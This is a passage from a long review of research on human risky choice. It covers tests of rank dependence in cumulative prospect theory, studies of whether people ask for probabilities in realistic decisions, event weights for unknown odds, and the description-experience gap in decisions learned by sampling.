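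Abdellaoui and colleagues argue more broadly that no single test should decide the matter. Wakker's bibliography lists 49 papers that contradict prospect theory, and they consider some of these results more serious than a missing effect. For example, Michael Birnbaum and William McIntosh found in 1996 that an outcome can lose weight when it moves from the middle to an extreme, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Abdellaoui and colleagues still maintain that more studies support the theory than contradict it, and that no rival with curved weights works as well in economics. This is a good reason to keep using the theory until a better one appears, but it is weaker evidence that people weight outcomes by rank.

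### Tests with larger stakes and fewer questions

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test with 697 people online, in seven versions designed to meet these objections. They displayed the prospects visually, and each participant drew 18 times from the probability distribution to become familiar with it. The shared prize could now be the best, middle or worst prize. In some tasks they changed it by $1 between the two options, so that it didn't cancel out. Six versions had only nine decisions, and five multiplied the prizes by 4 or 16.

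Averaged across all versions and scaled to the original stakes, the reduction was $4.39 when the shared prize was best, $4.34 when it was in the middle and $4.47 when it was worst. The 1992 formulas predict about $1.70, $3.20 and $9.40. The tasks without a common prize gave similar results. Rank therefore also had no effect at the bottom, where the critics had expected a stronger effect.

Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, objects that most versions enlarged the prizes but not the differences between the options, so participants still had little reason to think hard. Only one version combined a larger difference ($20) with real payment, and it paid just one participant in 20. Wakker notes that this version did hint at rank dependence, because the reductions differed by about 15% between the middle and top positions, roughly twice the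 standard error. However, the difference was in the opposite direction from what an inverse-S curve predicts, and with so many comparisons it may be due to chance.

Wakker also warns that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. A small effect could have been missed, but the standard parameters predict shifts many times larger than the pooled estimates' standard error of about 3%. A shared shortcut could still produce the same stable answers, and a more precise estimate would not rule that out.

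The proposed alternative, a general dislike of complexity, does not fit the published results. If people disliked complexity, they would value a prospect less when an experimenter divided its outcomes into more pieces. Wakker counts three papers in which people mostly did so, nine in which they mostly valued the prospect more, and five with no clear tendency.

### Which rule predicts better?

In *Composition rules in original and cumulative prospect theory*, Gonzalez and Wu (2022) estimated value and weighting functions from one set of answers, then tested how well each rule used them to predict other answers. Wakker defends weighting by rank, but cites this study among several which suggest that separate weighting may do just as well for students' choices between prospects with up to about four outcomes. Wakker argues that separate weighting fails when there are more outcomes, as the $6.90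 example illustrates. Laboratory experiments seldom use many outcomes, so they mostly compare the rules where they differ little.

*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) compared five theories using the choices of 177 undergraduates and about 95 business students. Each person made 100 choices between prospects and was paid for one of those choices, with prizes of up to $70 for the undergraduates and $750 for the business students. Rank-dependent utility, which has cumulative weights but does not treat gains and losses differently, best described about 60% of the individuals. Expected utility theory came next, and cumulative prospect theory best described almost no one.

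The cumulative theory did badly because of its treatment of losses. Harrison and Swarthout gave people money and then offered prospects that could take some of it away. Most people chose as if they looked only at what they would have left, so they treated losing $35 out of $70 as ending up with $35. The result is less clear for the group as a whole, because statistical tests favored cumulative prospect theory over each of the other four theories when Harrison and Swarthout pooled the undergraduates' choices as if one person had made them.

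The comparison of five theories shows that many people's choices fit curved weights better than plain probabilities. The success of rank-dependent utility cannot show whether rank matters, because every theory with a weighting curve used ranks rather than weighting each outcome separately.

### What would remain of the curve

If rank dependence is false, the measurements from single-prize prospects remain valid, because a single prize gets the weight w(p) with or without rank dependence. Wu and Gonzalez's analysis of their ladders assumed rank dependence, but the ladders would still show a bend in the curve without it. If each outcome is weighted separately, the term that changes from rung to rung is w(0.07 + k) − w(k), where k is the added chance, and this also measures how steep the curve is near k. A failure of rank dependence wouldn't mean that people ignore the odds, since Bernheim and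 Sprenger's subjects responded strongly to changes in probability.

If an outcome's weight depended only on its probability and not on its rank, the best and worst outcomes would not get extra weight for being extreme. Some applications in finance depend on that extra weight. Bernheim and Sprenger mention a study by Barberis, Abhiroop Mukherjee and Baolian Wang, who suppose that investors judge a stock by its last 60 monthly returns and overvalue stocks with a few spectacular months. Each month has the same probability, so without an effect of rank each would also get the same weight, including the spectacular ones.

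Researchers would also find it harder to treat the curve as a stable taste for risk that they can measure with simple prospects and apply to complicated ones. In many experiments, including Bernheim and Sprenger's, dividing an outcome into nearly identical pieces changes what people will pay, although the odds and the money stay almost the same. Neither rule explains why people will sometimes pay more and sometimes less.

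## Do people ask for probabilities in realistic decisions?

In almost every experiment described so far, the researchers gave people the odds in writing. Someone considering an operation or a new job has no written odds to consult. They have to decide what to ask, and they may never ask how likely the outcomes are. Since the 1990s, Oswald Huber, a psychologist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, and several colleagues have studied what people ask before making a risky decision. They conclude that most people show little interest in probabilities and instead look for a way to reduce the danger.

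### Letting people ask their own questions

Huber and colleagues call their method active information search. A participant reads a short description of a situation and of the options, at least one of which could turn out badly. The description leaves out the odds and most of the other facts. The participant can ask any number of questions about anything, and the experimenter answers with cards printed in advance. The experimenter records the questions in order, and the participant chooses when they feel they know enough.

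*Tracing the Decision Maker* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, 2005) describes a forerunner from 1980, in which Engländer and Tyszka had people choose a job, or a book to publish, by questioning three supposed experts. Engländer and Tyszka wanted to avoid the usual laboratory grid of options and labeled attributes, because people can see from the labels what to consider. Lotteries have the same drawback, since they give people only outcomes and probabilities to consider.

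Huber, Wider and Huber (1997), in *Active information search and complete information presentation in naturalistic risky decision tasks*, gave 32 non-students two realistic decisions. They either presented all the information at once, as in lottery experiments, or had people ask for it. Only a minority of those who had to ask were interested in probabilities. Precise probabilities played a part only when the experimenters had supplied them. People paid more attention to finding new options, keeping control of events and planning for the worst case.

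The decisions were the same and only the presentation differed, so the comparison suggests that people in experiments pay attention to probabilities partly because they are shown exact numbers. However, 32 people is a small sample, and "a minority" could mean almost any share below half.

### When more people ask

Wilke, Haug and Funke (2008), in *Risk-Specific Search for Risk-Defusing Operators*, give fuller counts. They interviewed 120 people in Germany, about half of them employed and the rest school pupils or students. Each person worked through three of twelve scenarios, asking questions and thinking aloud. The scenarios covered four kinds of risk: "normal" risks, such as measles or borrowing money; medium risks, such as stock investments; catastrophes, such as a volcanic eruption; and global risks, such as genetically modified food or the extinction of species. In the avian flu pandemic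 scenario, a participant might ask how many people in Germany were already affected, how likely the vaccine was to cause side effects in the brain, or whether doctors could treat those side effects.

The table shows how often people raised three subjects at least once. Each column covers 90 discussions of a scenario.

| Subject | Normal risks | Medium risks | Catastrophic risks | Global risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
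| Probability | 59% | 50% | 53% | 22% |
| Negative consequences | 91% | 90% | 84% | 93% |
| Positive consequences | 69% | 47% | 42% | 66% |

Overall, people raised probability in 46% of the discussions and negative consequences in 90%. For normal risks, a majority raised probability. The figures for probability may be higher because Wilke and colleagues counted remarks as well as questions. They made no distinction between wondering aloud whether side effects were likely and asking for a percentage.

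Participants in this study were also deciding for society rather than for themselves, which may have encouraged them to think about odds. Pollai and Kirchler (2012) found in *Differences in risk defusing behavior* that the chance of detecting a harm affected choices less when the participants themselves would bear the consequences than when other people would.

The figure for global risks may be low because people do not ask questions they think nobody can answer. Huber and Huber (2008), in *Gambles vs. quasi-realistic scenarios*, tested this idea with 54 participants by varying the hints that information was available. Participants asked about the odds more often when a scenario mentioned possible sources of that information. They also asked more often in gambles than in realistic scenarios, since people expect a gamble to have known odds. A second experiment, with 36 participants, found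 that asking depended on whether people expected an answer, not on whether they hoped for favorable odds.

This finding suggests that people who don't ask for probabilities may still care about them. An employee considering joining a start-up, for example, may care a great deal about its chance of survival, yet never ask for a figure because no one could give a credible one. Active information search measures what people think is worth asking, which depends on what they believe others know as well as on what they care about.

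The topic also matters. According to Wilke and colleagues, Huber and Siegfried Macho found in 2001 that people asked more about probabilities in a medical scenario than in business or social ones. Whether the decision concerned one person or a hundred made no difference. This is surprising, because a 10% risk is much easier to interpret as ten cases in a hundred than as a fact about one patient.

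However, the high interest in odds in one medical scenario may reflect that particular story more than medicine in general. Schulte-Mecklenbeck gave more than 360 people online tasks from medicine, law and business, two from each field, all with the same structure, outcomes and probabilities. Some search patterns were typical of one task but not of the other from the same field.

Tyszka and Zaleskiewicz (2006), in *When Does Information about Probability Count in Choices Under Risk?*, found that people also ask less about the odds when a decision has a moral side. Their participants showed little interest in outcomes either, so some of the indifference to probabilities may have been a reluctance to ask for anything. When a second study supplied the odds, people sometimes responded to them.

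Most of these decisions were imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly. Schulte-Mecklenbeck describes one exception, a study of genetic counseling by Shilo, Gerad and Goldman in which people faced real decisions. They cared most about the outcomes and consequences of their options, then about ways to eliminate the risk. It was hard to interest them in probabilities because they wanted "definite information stated with certainty". Higher stakes evidently do not always make people more interested in probabilities.

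### Ways of removing the danger

People often look instead for what Huber calls a risk-defusing operator, an action they plan to take in addition to one of the options to remove or reduce its risk. Huber (2017), in *Evaluation-Dependent Representation in Risk Defusing*, gives the example of someone considering travel to a country with a contagious disease. The traveler may ask whether a vaccine exists rather than how many visitors catch the disease. Drinking only bottled water could also prevent some infections, while insurance would compensate for a loss afterward.

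Wilke and colleagues distinguish between actions that control the danger, such as wearing protective clothing at work, and plans for the worst case, such as backing up files. They also include searching for a new option that keeps the benefits of the old one without its drawbacks, such as biological instead of chemical pest control. People looked for new options in response to most types of risk. They most often asked about control for global risks, and they asked about worst-case plans more for catastrophes than for other risks.

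In Huber's account, people who find a satisfactory action for an otherwise attractive option usually choose that option. In one experiment with 80 people, those who found no such action, or did not look for one, most often picked the option whose worst outcome was the least bad. Both ways of deciding require knowing only what outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, and Huber says people are often content to know just that.

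In three experiments by Huber and colleagues, more than 80% of people looked first at the good outcomes and used them to decide which options deserved more attention. They then checked the promising options for drawbacks. This saves effort because people don't have to work out how to reduce the risks of unattractive options. Under time pressure, though, most people began with a bad outcome. Huber and colleagues also found that 83% of people looked for an action that would prevent or offset a bad outcome, but only 39% looked for one that would make a good outcome more likely.

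Huber (2012), in *Risky Decisions*, argues that classical theories of decision cannot describe this behavior. Cumulative prospect theory starts from a fixed list of options and doesn't explain how someone comes to add "get vaccinated" to the list. A defender of the theory can reply that a trip with a vaccination is another prospect, with a lower chance of illness and a small extra cost. Wilke and colleagues quote Huber and others as accepting something close to this, since defusing a risk raises an option's expected utility by making the harm less likely or less severe.

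So the theory might still describe the final choice, even though it doesn't describe the search. But that would require people to take some account of how likely the harm would still be after they act. Schulte-Mecklenbeck lists an action's chance of success, along with its cost and effect, among the things that should influence whether people accept it. Someone who asks how well a vaccine works is indirectly asking about probability, even if they never ask how likely they are to fall ill.

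### Do people already have the odds they need?

According to Huber, people who choose the risky option are no more likely to have asked about probabilities than people who choose the safe one. This counts against the explanation that people don't ask because they have already decided on the safe option, as when someone who intends to stay at home has no use for the infection rate abroad. In some of the scenarios, every option was uncertain, so nobody could avoid the risk by choosing a safe one.

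Wilke and colleagues found that people raised probability least often for global risks, where only 37% chose the riskier option, compared with 71% for normal risks. This pattern is consistent with the rival explanation, but it comes from comparing different kinds of scenario, and the global scenarios could have made people cautious and also made the odds seem unknowable. Huber's reply compares people by what they chose, which is the more relevant test.

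Perhaps people do not ask because they already have a rough idea of the odds. Most adults know that flights seldom crash and that new restaurants often fail. Huber rejects this as a general explanation, citing the 2001 study in which he and Macho looked for signs that people were supplying probabilities from their own knowledge. In four realistic tasks, they found that participants did not introduce or infer any probabilities they could have used. But the scenarios were unfamiliar, so they are weaker evidence about decisions that people make often, such as whether to drive in snow, where experience may have taught them the odds.

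### Inferring the odds from the payoff

People may also estimate the odds from the options themselves. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, point out that large rewards are usually unlikely, so the size of a payoff is a clue to its probability. They checked this in six settings, including roulette, 34,443 bets on British horse races, and life insurance.

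Markets can produce the link. Suppose a player pays l for a chance p of a net gain of g. A seller will not offer terms that are too generous, and players will avoid terms that are too mean, so competition pushes bets toward being fair:

p × g = (1 − p) × l

Solving for the probability gives

p = l / (l + g)

The chance of winning is roughly the price of a bet divided by the total sum a winner receives. A $1 bet on a single number in roulette returns $36, including the stake, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 36. The true chance on an American wheel is 1 in 38, and the casino profits from the difference. For the horse races, the rule was off by an average of four percentage points.

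The link between larger rewards and lower chances of getting them is looser outside betting. Among 136 bulls in a catalog of semen for dairy farmers, those whose daughters were expected to bring more profit tended to have lower conception rates, with a correlation of −0.39. Among all 1,905 bulls available to companies, the correlation was only −0.13. Pleskac and Hertwig explain that companies do not sell semen that is poor on both measures, and removing the worst bulls makes the trade-off look stronger among the rest. More influential psychology journals tended to accept fewer papers, with a correlation of −0.26. In a bargaining game, partners refused the deal more often when people tried to keep more of a shared sum.

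Pleskac and Hertwig then tested whether people use the link. Each of 138 students earned $2 and could spend it on a gamble with a prize of $2.50, $4, $10 or $20. Each student saw only one of these prizes. The students had to estimate how many of 100 marbles were winners before opening an envelope that contained the number. The rule predicts estimates of 80, 50, 20 and 10. Wishful thinking would have made the larger prizes seem more likely, and in standard expected utility theory the size of a prize should not affect how likely it seems. Leuker, Pachur and colleagues (2017) report in *Exploiting Risk–Reward Structures in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the estimates fell as the prize rose, and that this influenced whether the students played.

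However, the students had to state a number before choosing, so they may have worked out odds they would otherwise have ignored. Leuker and colleagues avoided this problem in three experiments with 352 people. Participants first chose between gambles or put prices on them. For one group larger prizes were less likely, for another they were more likely, and for a third the prizes and the odds were unrelated. Nobody pointed out the pattern. Participants then chose between a sure sum and a larger prize with an unknown probability, and estimated odds only afterwards.

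People who had seen that large prizes were rare preferred the uncertain option when its prize was small, but not when it was large. People who had seen the opposite pattern did the reverse. Prize size made no such difference to people who had seen no pattern. People can evidently learn a link between payoffs and odds without instruction, and use it when they aren't told the odds.

These results weaken the inference from "people do not ask for the odds" to "people do not use them". But they do not show that the people in Huber's scenarios were inferring probabilities, and the study with Macho suggests that they were not. Pleskac and Hertwig defined the rule only for gambles with a price and a single prize, which suit it well. A patient can't use it to judge how likely a side effect is, because nobody sets the severity of side effects to make a fair bet. In two of the three learning experiments,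 participants had also just seen a long series of stated probabilities, which may have made them think in probabilities.

If people infer odds in this way, their choices are harder to interpret. Suppose someone turns down an uncertain chance of a very large prize. A researcher might conclude that extra money means little to this person at that level, when the person actually doubted they would win because the prize was so large. Cumulative prospect theory treats the value of money and the weight of an event as separate, but they aren't separate if people use the size of a prize to judge how likely they are to win it.

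### The risky choices people describe

How often do people face decisions that resemble lotteries, with a known price and known odds? For *Mapping the Ecology of Risk*, Frey and Fischer (2025) surveyed 4,380 people in Switzerland and compiled a list of 100 risky choices from their answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Risky Choices of Modern Life*, each person described one choice, either their own or an acquaintance's. Some were asked for a case in which the person took the risk, and others for one in which the person played safe. Frey and Fischer deliberately left "risky choice" undefined so that both roulette and founding a company could count.

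According to Popular Science's *The 100 life decisions people dread most, according to psychologists* (2025), people most often named accepting a new job, followed by quitting one, investing money, driving, becoming self-employed and buying a house. The mix of decisions about work, health, money and other areas of life was much the same before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Few of these choices come with stated probabilities. An investor may have past returns to go by, and a driver could look up accident rates, but no table gives the chance that a particular person will be happy in a particular job. The possible outcomes are also hard to list in advance, and many depend on what the person does later. Quitting a job is less risky for someone who has saved six months' salary or can return to their old employer, and Huber's participants asked about arrangements of this kind.

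Researchers have tended to study different choices from those the public regards as risky. *Three perspectives on decisions under risk and uncertainty* (Fischer, Lob and Frey, 2024) compares 214 choices taken from research, from the public, and from the literature on decisions with measurable effects on people's lives. In *Studying risky choices*, Fischer, Lob and Frey say they gathered these through population surveys, a survey of experts and reviews of published work. In *Laypeople's and Researchers' Perspectives on Real-Life Risky Choices*, they compared the public's 100 choices with 63 from research and found that the two lists had only 18% of their choices in common. The 63 came from questionnaires about how often people take real risks, not from lotteries. Researchers use these questionnaires to check whether laboratory measures of risk taking relate to behaviour outside the laboratory,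 so even this check omits much of what people regard as risky.

In *Lab and life* (2024), Fischer, Lob and Frey also asked 825 people to imagine that they were about to make these choices and to say how much various factors would play a role. On average, people rated the features of the options, time, experience and knowledge, and their own goals as more relevant to the public's choices than to the researchers', and social factors as less relevant.

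This is closer to asking people directly whether they consider the odds, but it does not show whether they do. People rated broad classes of factors, so a high rating for the features of the options could reflect thinking about probabilities or about something else, such as salary. The answers are also predictions about imagined decisions, and people may overstate how carefully they would weigh things or fail to notice what influences them.

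We can learn even less about the use of odds from Frey and Fischer's inventory, because it records which choices people call risky and not how they made them. Someone who names "investing money" may have compared default rates or followed a friend's tip, and the entry would be the same. We also can't tell from the inventory how often people face each choice, since each person named only one, and a memorable decision is more likely to come to mind than a routine one. To find out whether people considered the odds, researchers would have to ask them about particular decisions during or soon after the choice, and check their answers against the information they had looked up.

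## What happens to the theory when the odds are not stated?

Most risky choices outside the laboratory come without stated odds, and many people never ask for any. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the 1979 version of prospect theory for prospects with stated probabilities. The 1992 version also covers choices without them, because it can assign decision weights directly to events, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "the company fails", whether or not anyone can say how likely the events are.

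### Weights for events

An event weight, W(E), measures how much an event E counts when a gain depends on it. An impossible event has a weight of 0, a certain event has a weight of 1, and making an event broader never lowers its weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights do not have to add up, so the weights of "rain" and "no rain" can total less than 1.

Suppose an employee owns shares in a start-up. The shares will be worth $200,000 if a larger company buys the firm, $50,000 if the firm survives on its own, and nothing if it fails. Nobody knows the odds, but this employee's choices imply a weight of 0.15 for "bought" and 0.45 for "bought or survives". The decision weights follow by subtraction, as with stated odds. The $200,000 outcome gets 0.15, the $50,000 outcome gets 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, and the zero outcome gets the remaining 0.55.

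A researcher can measure such weights without mentioning a probability. If a person is indifferent between c dollars for sure and x dollars if event E happens, then W(E) = v(c) / v(x). In *Choice-Based Elicitation and Decomposition of Decision Weights for Gains and Losses*, Abdellaoui, Vossman and Weber first used the trade-off method to find each person's value function, v, and then derived event weights from certainty equivalents. They found that the weights differed between gains and losses and showed bounded subadditivity, which means that an event matters more when it makes an impossible prize possible, or a possible prize certain, than when it makes a possible prize more likely.

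For example, "cold" and "mild" weather might each have a weight of 0.25, while "cold or mild" has a weight of 0.40. Cold weather then adds a weight of 0.25 to a bet that would otherwise pay nothing, but only 0.15 to a bet that already pays in mild weather. The inverse-S curve describes the same unevenness for stated odds, so it does not arise only because people misuse percentages. However, the measurement assumed that cumulative prospect theory was correct, so it cannot test the theory as a whole.

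### Belief and source

An event weight combines how likely a person thinks the event is with how much that likelihood counts. Tversky and Craig Fox separated the two in the 1990s with a two-stage account, in which the person first judges a probability, π(E), and then weights it:

W(E) = w(π(E))

A high event weight can come from either step. To tell the two apart, a researcher can either ask the person how likely the event is or find the stated chance of winning a prize that the person considers as good as winning the same prize if the event occurs.

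Abdellaoui, Vossman and Weber also inferred subjective probabilities from choices, and these were subadditive too. The curve for stated odds therefore cannot explain all of the unevenness in event weights. People's probability judgments may not be additive, or people may treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

Daniel Ellsberg argued for the second possibility in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. If the same weighting curve applied to both urns, these people would have to believe that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible if the two chances add up to 100%.

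A common solution is to give each source of uncertainty its own curve:

W(E) = w_s(π(E))

Here s is the source of uncertainty, such as an urn with known contents, the weather or the stock market. *Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020) reviews earlier work in which economists often found lower sensitivity when the odds are unknown than when they are stated. Some studies also find lower elevation, which means people are less willing to bet.

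### Does this rescue the theory?

Event weights let the theory describe choices without stated odds, but they also make it much more flexible. With the employee's three possible outcomes, any two probabilities determine the third, whereas event weights require six separate numbers, one for each outcome and one for each pair of outcomes. With ten possible outcomes, there are 9 free probabilities and 1,022 free weights.

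The theory's best-known claim, that people overweight unlikely events, also loses its meaning. A weight of 0.19 for an event shows overweighting only if the event is less than 19% likely, and nobody knows how likely a buyout of this particular start-up is. The two-stage account makes the claim meaningful again by comparing the weight with the person's own estimate of the probability. But if each source of uncertainty has its own weighting curve, we cannot use a curve measured with percentages in a laboratory to predict how the employee will treat the shares.

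The theory still makes some testable predictions. An event should have the same weight whether the prize is $100 or $500, and its decision weight should change with the prize's rank among the possible outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger did not find that change when the odds were stated. Testing these predictions would show whether people's choices are consistent, but not whether people consider how likely the events are. A researcher could calculate weights even from the choices of an employee who asks only whether a former employer would take them back.

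A more demanding test needs events whose odds the researcher knows but the person has to discover. Psychologists have created such events by letting people sample from prospects before they choose.

### Learning the odds by sampling

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three problems each, from a set of six. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The others saw two unlabeled buttons, one for each option, and each click showed one outcome, drawn at random according to that option's probabilities. They could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one option to play for real. Each point was worth 2 cents.

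One problem offered a choice between 3 points for sure and an 80% chance of 4 points. Under the 1992 formulas, the gamble is worth about 2.3 points, so the prediction is that people will take the sure 3. Among students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The table shows how often students took the risk in the four problems that included a sure option.

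| Risky option | Sure option | Read the odds | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance to win 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance to win 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance to lose 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance to lose 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

The students who read the odds followed the fourfold pattern in every problem except the first, where they split almost evenly. Those who sampled chose the opposite of what the pattern predicts in every problem. They chose as if they gave the rare outcome (the 32 points, or the 20% chance of getting nothing) less weight than its probability warrants. Psychologists call this difference between the two groups the description-experience gap.

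### How small samples hide rare events

The simplest explanation is that many people who sampled did not know about the rare outcome. The median student made only 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each option. The chance of never seeing a 10% outcome in seven draws is 0.9^7, or about 48%.

| Probability of the outcome | Never seen in 7 draws | In 20 draws | In 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
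| 20% | 21% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 48% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 2.5% | 84% | 60% | 28% |

A person would need 29 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once if its probability is 10%, and 119 draws if its probability is 2.5%.

People who learn the odds by sampling are more likely to see a rare outcome too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people each drawing 20 times from an option with a 10% outcome. About 285 of them will see it twice, which is the correct proportion, while about 392 will see it once or never and 323 will see it three times or more. The average is still correct, because some of the 323 see the outcome many times. But each person makes only one choice, so the few who see it far too often do not make up for the larger number who see it too seldom.

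The outcomes the students saw affected their choices. They chose the option containing a rare prize 23% of the time when the prize appeared less often than its probability implied, and 58% of the time when it appeared at least as often as expected.

However, the samples in this experiment were unusually lopsided. In the two problems with a 20% chance of getting nothing, 49 of the 50 students who sampled drew the zero on fewer than 20% of their draws. With seven draws, chance alone should produce this result for about 58% of people. The 52-percentage-point difference in the first problem is therefore probably larger than a typical experiment would find.

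### The size of the gap

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. People who sampled outcomes were 9.7 percentage points more likely than people who read the odds to choose as if they underweighted the rare outcome. The share of choices that the 1992 formulas predicted correctly was also 13.4 percentage points lower among people who sampled.

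The gap was about 20 percentage points when one option was a sure amount. When both options were risky, it was about 7.5 points by the second measure and almost disappeared by the first. This may be partly because two risky options can each contain a rare outcome, so underweighting one offsets underweighting the other. Researchers who study only choices between a gamble and a sure amount will therefore find a larger gap than those who use a wider range of problems.

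Samples were often small, with a median of 20 draws per problem, and in 36% of cases people chose without having seen every possible outcome. But sampling error did not explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 choices in which the frequencies a person had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities. A gap remained among these choices, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately.

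People may also give more weight to what they saw last. In the 2004 experiment, the average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare outcome is less likely than a common one to be among the last few draws. In the meta-analysis, however, later draws mattered more only when people decided for themselves when to stop. They may stop soon after a striking outcome, which would make the last draws predict the choice even if people had not forgotten the earlier ones.

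### A test of four causes

People who sample outcomes differ from people who read percentages in several ways at once. They may see an unrepresentative sample, forget some of it, or doubt that it reflects the true odds. They also see a series of outcomes instead of a number. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated the effects of these differences in an experiment with 198 people in Nottingham.

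Each gamble was a virtual deck of cards in two colors, one for each outcome. One group read the percentage of each color. A second group turned over all 40 cards one by one, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen when they chose, so they had the same information as the first group in a different form. Cubitt and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. To test the effect of memory, they removed the record. To test the effect of unknown odds, they kept the record but did not tell people that the 40 cards were the whole deck. A final group also did not know how large the deck was relative to their sample, and they saw only 18 cards, so the proportions they saw could not match the true ones exactly.

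Everyone chose between gambles and sure amounts. For gambles with a rare outcome, the groups that sampled were on average 9.35 percentage points less likely than the first group to choose as if they overweighted it, almost the same as the 9.7 points in the meta-analysis. Each of the four changes shifted choices in the expected direction, but only unrepresentative samples had a statistically significant effect on their own, and only when the rare outcome appeared less often than its odds implied.

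Cubitt and colleagues also estimated weighting curves from each person's certainty equivalents, allowing for the shape of their value function. The group that read percentages had an inverse-S curve, and so did every group that saw the whole deck. When people saw too few of the rare cards, the weights for rare outcomes were close to the true probabilities. These people apparently still overweighted rare outcomes relative to how often they had seen them, which roughly offset having seen too few. A researcher who compared their choices only with the true odds might conclude that they treated probabilities correctly.

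The other causes may still matter. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. People who saw the whole deck but had no record of it gave unlikely prizes significantly less weight than people who read the percentages. They may have forgotten some of the cards, or become more cautious because they knew their memory was unreliable.

### Do people weight experienced odds differently?

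Other studies disagree about the curve for sampled odds. Wulff and colleagues list 32 published analyses. Twelve found that people underweighted rare outcomes, and 14 found that they overweighted them. Three found overweighting that was weaker than with stated odds, one found almost no distortion, and two were inconclusive. The studies differed in how people sampled, which options they saw and how researchers estimated the weights, so we can't tell which finding is right by counting the results.

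Even studies that controlled what people saw partly disagree. In 2009 Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart had people draw 40 times, with frequencies that matched the true probabilities, and still found underweighting. In Aydogan and Gao's experiment, students in Rotterdam either read the contents of urns with 20 balls or drew every ball. The estimated sensitivity was 0.43 for those who read and 0.61 for those who drew. Both figures imply an inverse-S curve, but the curve was less bent after sampling. However, the analysis included only 88 students, so the difference could have been due to chance.

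Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (2025), cite two 2016 studies that found the opposite difference. Andreas Glöckner and colleagues and David Kellen and colleagues used the frequencies that each person had actually seen, and both teams found that people overweighted rare outcomes more after sampling than after reading the odds. This is compatible with the gap in choices. Someone who sees a 10% prize once in 20 draws may treat its chance as 8%, which overweights the 5% they saw but still underweights the true 10%.

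The type of problem may explain part of the conflict. Wulff and colleagues fitted curves to choices people made after sampling the outcomes. Weights close to the observed frequencies fit best when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount. When they chose between two gambles, an inverse-S curve fit best, as it did with stated odds. Wulff and colleagues advise caution because most of the experiments used too narrow a range of problems to measure weights reliably.

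Tiede and colleagues tested source dependence more directly by describing one option and letting people sample the other. If the source of the information determined the curve, people should have weighted the two options differently, but they did not. The usual differences did appear between people who had read about both options and people who had sampled both. The way people learn about one option apparently affects how they treat the other, perhaps because they put both into a common form to compare them. A separate curve for each source cannot explain this unless the curve also depends on the other options available.

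### Inferring weights from pooled choices

In early studies, researchers inferred underweighting from the choices of whole groups. Michel Regenwetter and Maria Robinson objected in 2017 that the majority's choice can fit a theory on every question even if no individual's choices do. If three people each answer three questions and each departs from the theory on a different one, then on each question two of the three agree with the theory, although nobody follows it on all three.

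Hertwig and Pleskac, in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap* (2018), summarize the alternative Regenwetter and Robinson proposed. The six problems from 2004, each in a described and a sampled version, allow 2^12 = 4,096 combinations of preferences. Regenwetter and Robinson worked out which combinations each hypothesis permits, and allowed preferences to vary between people and occasions. They then calculated how much better or worse each hypothesis explained the choices than a model that permits every combination.

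Separate analyses of described and sampled choices supported no strong conclusion about weighting. In a combined analysis, the 2004 data favored, by a factor of about 300, the hypothesis that people overweight described outcomes and underweight sampled ones. The hypothesis that people overweight both to the same degree did worse than the unrestricted model by a factor of about 100 million. The original conclusion therefore held in an analysis that allowed for differences between people.

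Hertwig, who was one of the original experimenters, and Pleskac welcomed this result in their reply but questioned its meaning, because Regenwetter and Robinson had compared choices with the true probabilities, not with what each person had seen. In two later experiments, which encouraged or required people to draw larger samples, the evidence for a reversal was weaker, with factors of more than 100 and more than 10. Hertwig and Pleskac think this decline suggests that differences in people's samples had affected the result.

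Pooling people's choices can mislead. Suppose everyone draws five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of $10, and then chooses between it and $1 for sure. About 59% will never see the $10, and they will take the dollar. The other 41% will have seen the prize in at least a fifth of their draws, and they may all choose the gamble. The majority choice then looks like underweighting, even if everyone who saw the prize overweighted it. Aydogan and Gao make a similar argument about averages. If half of a group sees a prize in 0% of draws and the other half in 20%, the group's average weight is lower than the weight that an inverse-S curve gives to 10%.

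Using each person's own sample avoids this problem but introduces another, because it assumes that people remember every draw equally well. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, consider a simple learning rule in which each draw moves a person's estimate part of the way toward what they have just seen:

new estimate = old estimate + A × (latest draw − old estimate)

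The latest draw counts as 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and A is the learning rate. Suppose a person starts with an estimate of zero, has a learning rate of 0.3, and sees a prize once in ten draws. The final estimate is 30% if the prize comes last, but only about 1% if it comes first, because the estimate fades with each later draw. A researcher who uses the observed frequency of 10% in both cases will find strong overweighting in the first case and strong underweighting in the second, although the person never distorted an estimate.

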